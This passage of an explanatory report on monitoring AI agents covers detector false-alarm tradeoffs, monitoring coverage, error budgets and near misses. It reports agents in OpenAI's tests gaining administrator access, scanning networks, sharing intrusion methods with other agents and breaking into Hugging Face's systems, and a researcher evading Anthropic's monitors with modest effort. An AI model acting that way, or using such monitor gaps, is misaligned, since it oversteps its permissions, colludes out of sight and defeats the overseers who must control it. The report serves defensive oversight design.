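| One detector fires | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| Both fire, independent mistakes | 4.05 | 5 | 45% | 0.95 |
| Both fire, half of the first's false alarms shared | 4.05 | 250 | 1.6% | 0.95 |
| Either fires, independent mistakes | 4.95 | 995 | 0.5% | 0.05 |

Requiring both detectors to flag a run cuts false alarms from 500 a day to five, but nearly doubles the number of missed faults. The company could page an engineer when both detectors flag a run and have a reviewer read a sample of the runs that only one flagged.

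Two model graders that read the same transcript might produce the results in the third row, because an unusual but harmless instruction can trigger false alarms from both. A model grader and a network log make a better pair, because the grader's false alarms come mostly from odd wording and the log's from new suppliers or software updates. This pair works badly for faults that don't involve contacting an unlisted address, because the log misses all of them. For an unauthorised payment, the second signal should come from the payment system.

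Monitoring fewer runs also helps if the faults are concentrated in those runs. Suppose all five faults occur among 1,000 daily runs that can move money. A single detector on those runs would raise about 4.5 real alerts and 10 false ones, so 31% of alerts would be real. Sensitivity stays the same only if the company is right about where the faults occur.

### What developers report about their own monitoring

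A detector finds nothing in runs that it doesn't monitor. The overall chance of detecting a fault is therefore:

detection rate = share of faulty runs monitored × sensitivity

If a monitor flags 90% of the faulty runs it checks, and it checks 80% of all faulty runs, its detection rate is 72%. The share of all runs monitored can be misleading, because faults may cluster in the unmonitored runs. Before OpenAI's July incident, for example, the company already monitored the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's coding-agent use. But it did not run these monitors on the tests in which the agents broke out, so their detection rate there was zero.

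The developers' own accounts contain few numbers.

| Report | Coverage or detection | Who measured it | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, before the July incident | "A significant majority" of internal coding-agent use | OpenAI | Gives no percentage |
| OpenAI, looking back | Its later monitors would have paged staff over a day before the intrusion | OpenAI | OpenAI already knew what to look for |
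| OpenAI, automatic review of actions | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested | OpenAI, in preliminary experiments | Gives no false-positive rate |
| Anthropic's transcript review | 6 affected runs found in 141,006 | Anthropic | Can't count faults that the review missed |

OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning is plausible but generous. The company improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred for its reviews after the incident. Testing a detector on the incident that shaped it reveals little about how well it will detect the next one, as Wu's rules for spotting invented digests also showed. Without a false-positive rate, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how many other pages its staff would have received that week.

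Only OpenAI's figure for coding agents comes from agents doing ordinary work. The others come from tests with reduced safeguards, and agents may behave better with full safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production software and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its level in those tests.

Independent checks have been narrow so far. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its July incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that their remit covered only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its monitors had picked up earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise, looked more broadly at agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR (2026) reports that in a separate test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, one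 of its researchers evaded the existing monitors with modest effort but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. This would close the gap that mattered in July, but the requirement alone doesn't show how much of this activity is monitored.

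### Error budgets or incidents

An error budget is a poor tool for faults such as unauthorised payments. The company's agents make 1.4 million runs in 28 days, so an objective of 99.99% would allow 140 faults. If one run in 10,000 includes an unauthorised payment, the burn rate is exactly 1, and nobody is paged while the agents make 140 such payments.

An unauthorised action may also be the first of several. In OpenAI's tests, agents that found a way into a system shared the method with other agents. Investigating the first case can prevent the rest, but a team that waits for the error budget to run out loses that chance.

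The alternative is a budget of zero faults, which means somebody must investigate every fault as an incident. With one detector, there would be so many false alarms that the company would open about 500 investigations a day, and staff would soon close them unread. The company also could not confirm that it had met this target, since the fault rate could still be about three in 10,000 after 10,000 clean runs. A manager whose bonus depends on zero incidents would have a reason to record an unauthorised payment as a misunderstanding.

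These objections apply more to alerts than to confirmed faults, so the company can treat the two differently. It allows no error budget for confirmed unauthorised payments and investigates every one. For alerts, it sets an ordinary objective for review time, such as 95% reviewed within 30 minutes. With two independent signals, the company gets about nine pages a day, or 253 in 28 days, and the objective would allow about 13 late reviews.

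OpenAI has adopted a similar time limit and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The burden of proof matters more than the exact number of minutes, because an unclear alert now leads to a pause instead of a discussion. Half an hour is still too slow for actions that take seconds, such as payments. For these, the company needs a control that blocks the action, with the alert as a backup.

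### Near misses

A near miss is a fault, or an attempted one, that happens to cause no serious harm. OpenAI had several before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, according to its technical report on the incident.

| Date | Signal | Time before the intrusion | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | About 6 weeks | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
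| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | 2 weeks | Staff traced it to a test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access | 6 days | OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |

Blocked actions gave a shorter warning. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, and about 35 hours later an agent got through. An alert on the failed attempts could have reached someone in that time, although OpenAI's report doesn't establish how many harmless attempts fail in a normal week.

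That gap also affects how to judge the 27 June decision. If the tool had flagged dozens of harmless scans that month, stopping a run for each would have seemed excessive, even though the warning looks obvious now. OpenAI concludes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Pausing a test usually only wastes computing time and causes a delay, so the threshold for doing so can be low. Pausing the support agent sends about 357 conversations a day to people, which justifies a higher threshold.

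OpenAI's new response plan will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary, successful or not, and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

Agents often try to open files that have moved or that they have no right to read, so a company that treats every blocked action as an incident would have too many to investigate. It can instead rank blocked actions by what would have happened if the control had failed. An invoice agent's blocked attempt to read an old folder can wait for the weekly review, but a blocked attempt to raise its own payment limit should page someone, even though no money moved.
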